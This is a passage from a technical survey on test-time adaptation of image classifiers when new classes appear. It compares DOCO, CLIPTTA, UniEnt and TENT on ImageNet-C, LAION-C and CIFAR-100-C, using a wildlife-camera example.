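On ImageNet-C, averaged over six new-class datasets, DOCO reached 61.5% accuracy and 82.7% AUROC, compared with 49.8% and 68.0% without adaptation. Seven of the eleven other adaptation methods had a lower AUROC than the unadapted classifier. DOCO's results changed little when new classes made up 10% of the stream instead of 50%, with 61.7% accuracy and 79.8% AUROC.

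Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Domain Alignment* that matching statistics doesn't guarantee correct labels. In their counterexample, four classes have features at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a shift reverses the sign of every feature. The mean, the standard deviation and all similarities between images stay the same, so DOCO's loss is zero. But every image now sits exactly on the prototype of the wrong class, so the filter would accept them all as known.

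A real shift is unlikely to be this neat, but Bian and colleagues also found that DOCO's updates can lower its loss while reducing the correct class's lead over the other classes. To address this, they train a small correction network before deployment, using labelled training images and corrupted copies of them.

### CLIPTTA: adapting an image-and-text model

*CLIPTTA* (Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues, 2025) adapts CLIP by replacing entropy minimisation with a loss closer to the one used in CLIP's original training. This loss compares each image with the captions predicted for the whole batch, so confident predictions on similar images can correct a wrong one. As one class comes to dominate the batch, the training signal shrinks towards zero, which slows the model's collapse into predicting a single label.

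To handle new classes, CLIPTTA gives each image a weight from its MCM score s:

w = sigmoid(s − α)

Images with w above 0.5 count as known. The method learns the threshold α together with the model, using an extra loss that pushes the average scores of the two groups apart.

### Compared with an untouched classifier

The table gives accuracy, then AUROC. The last column shows each paper's own method, so its figures are probably favourable estimates. In Yang and colleagues' tests, "UniEnt" refers to UniEnt+ combined with a stronger adaptation method than TENT. LAION-C contains more extreme distortions than ImageNet-C, such as mosaics and stickers.

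| Test | Untouched | TENT | UniEnt | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C, textures (Lee and colleagues) | 53.25% / 62.37% | 22.86% / 61.13% | 57.02% / 73.91% | 62.81% / 94.54% |
| ImageNet-C, textures (Lee and colleagues) | 28.22% / 71.55% | 35.12% / 47.30% | 44.46% / 64.01% | 47.96% / 82.91% |
| ImageNet-C, six datasets (Yang and colleagues) | 49.8% / 68.0% | 22.4% / 50.9% | 57.8% / 77.0% | 61.5% / 82.7% |
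| LAION-C, six datasets (Yang and colleagues) | 16.2% / 55.2% | 0.3% / 50.9% | 23.8% / 60.8% | 25.4% / 64.9% |
| Ordinary ImageNet, places (Lafon and colleagues) | 66.7% / 90.1% | 12.4% / 49.9% | 65.2% / 95.4% | 67.6% / 97.7% |

Adapting the classifier mainly improves accuracy, which no post-hoc detector can do. If the camera's accuracy rose as much as DOCO's did on ImageNet-C, about 117 more of every 1,000 known animals would get the right label. On ordinary ImageNet images there was little to correct, and CLIPTTA mostly improved detection.

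Once the classifier adapts, a filtering mistake can make its labels less accurate as well as cause false alarms. With UniEnt, mistaking night-time foxes for wolves trains the classifier to be unsure about foxes, including ones it used to label correctly. Adapting without a filter can also fail badly, as TENT did on LAION-C, where its accuracy was 0.3%.

The choice is harder when wolves are rare. Like DART, UniEnt splits a batch into two groups even when it contains only known animals. When Li and Shelhamer removed all new classes from the CIFAR-10-C stream, UniEnt's accuracy was 83.84%, against 87.93% for TENT. On ImageNet-C, however, TENT's accuracy fell to 9.64% even without new classes, while UniEnt reached 37.30% and OSTTA 40.61%. If only one in a thousand of a camera's photographs shows a wolf, ignoring suspicious images may therefore be safer than training the classifier to be less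 certain about them.

The type of normalisation matters too. Li and Shelhamer tested SAR, a method that skips unreliable images, with different shares of new classes. With batch normalisation, accuracy fell from 29.63% to 18.42% as the share rose from 25% to 75%. On a transformer with layer normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, accuracy stayed between 53.73% and 55.58%.

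Owners who adapt the classifier lose several advantages of freezing it. The same photograph can get a different label next week, so earlier accuracy tests no longer describe the system in use. This is also true of DOCO, which keeps the weights fixed but changes the labels by changing the prompt. Any update, like retraining, can also make the detector's stored statistics and threshold outdated. DOCO tries to restore the original features, which might keep the stored statistics usable, but Yang and colleagues tested it only with scores computed from the outputs.

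Adaptation also requires access to the model's internals and enough computing power to train it on site. Lee and colleagues' method took 0.083 seconds per batch of small images, compared with 0.024 for TENT. DOCO used 16.6 GB of graphics memory for batches of 64 ImageNet-C images, which is impractical for a computer beside a camera in a forest. UniEnt and primary-auxiliary filtering don't need the original training images, so owners who never received them could still use either method.

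The owners can limit the risk by keeping a copy of the source classifier and comparing it with the adapted version on a small labelled sample every few weeks. If the adapted version isn't more accurate, they can restore the original weights or prompt. The sample should include accepted photographs as well as flagged ones, because a classifier that has become overconfident makes many of its mistakes on accepted photographs, which nobody checks.
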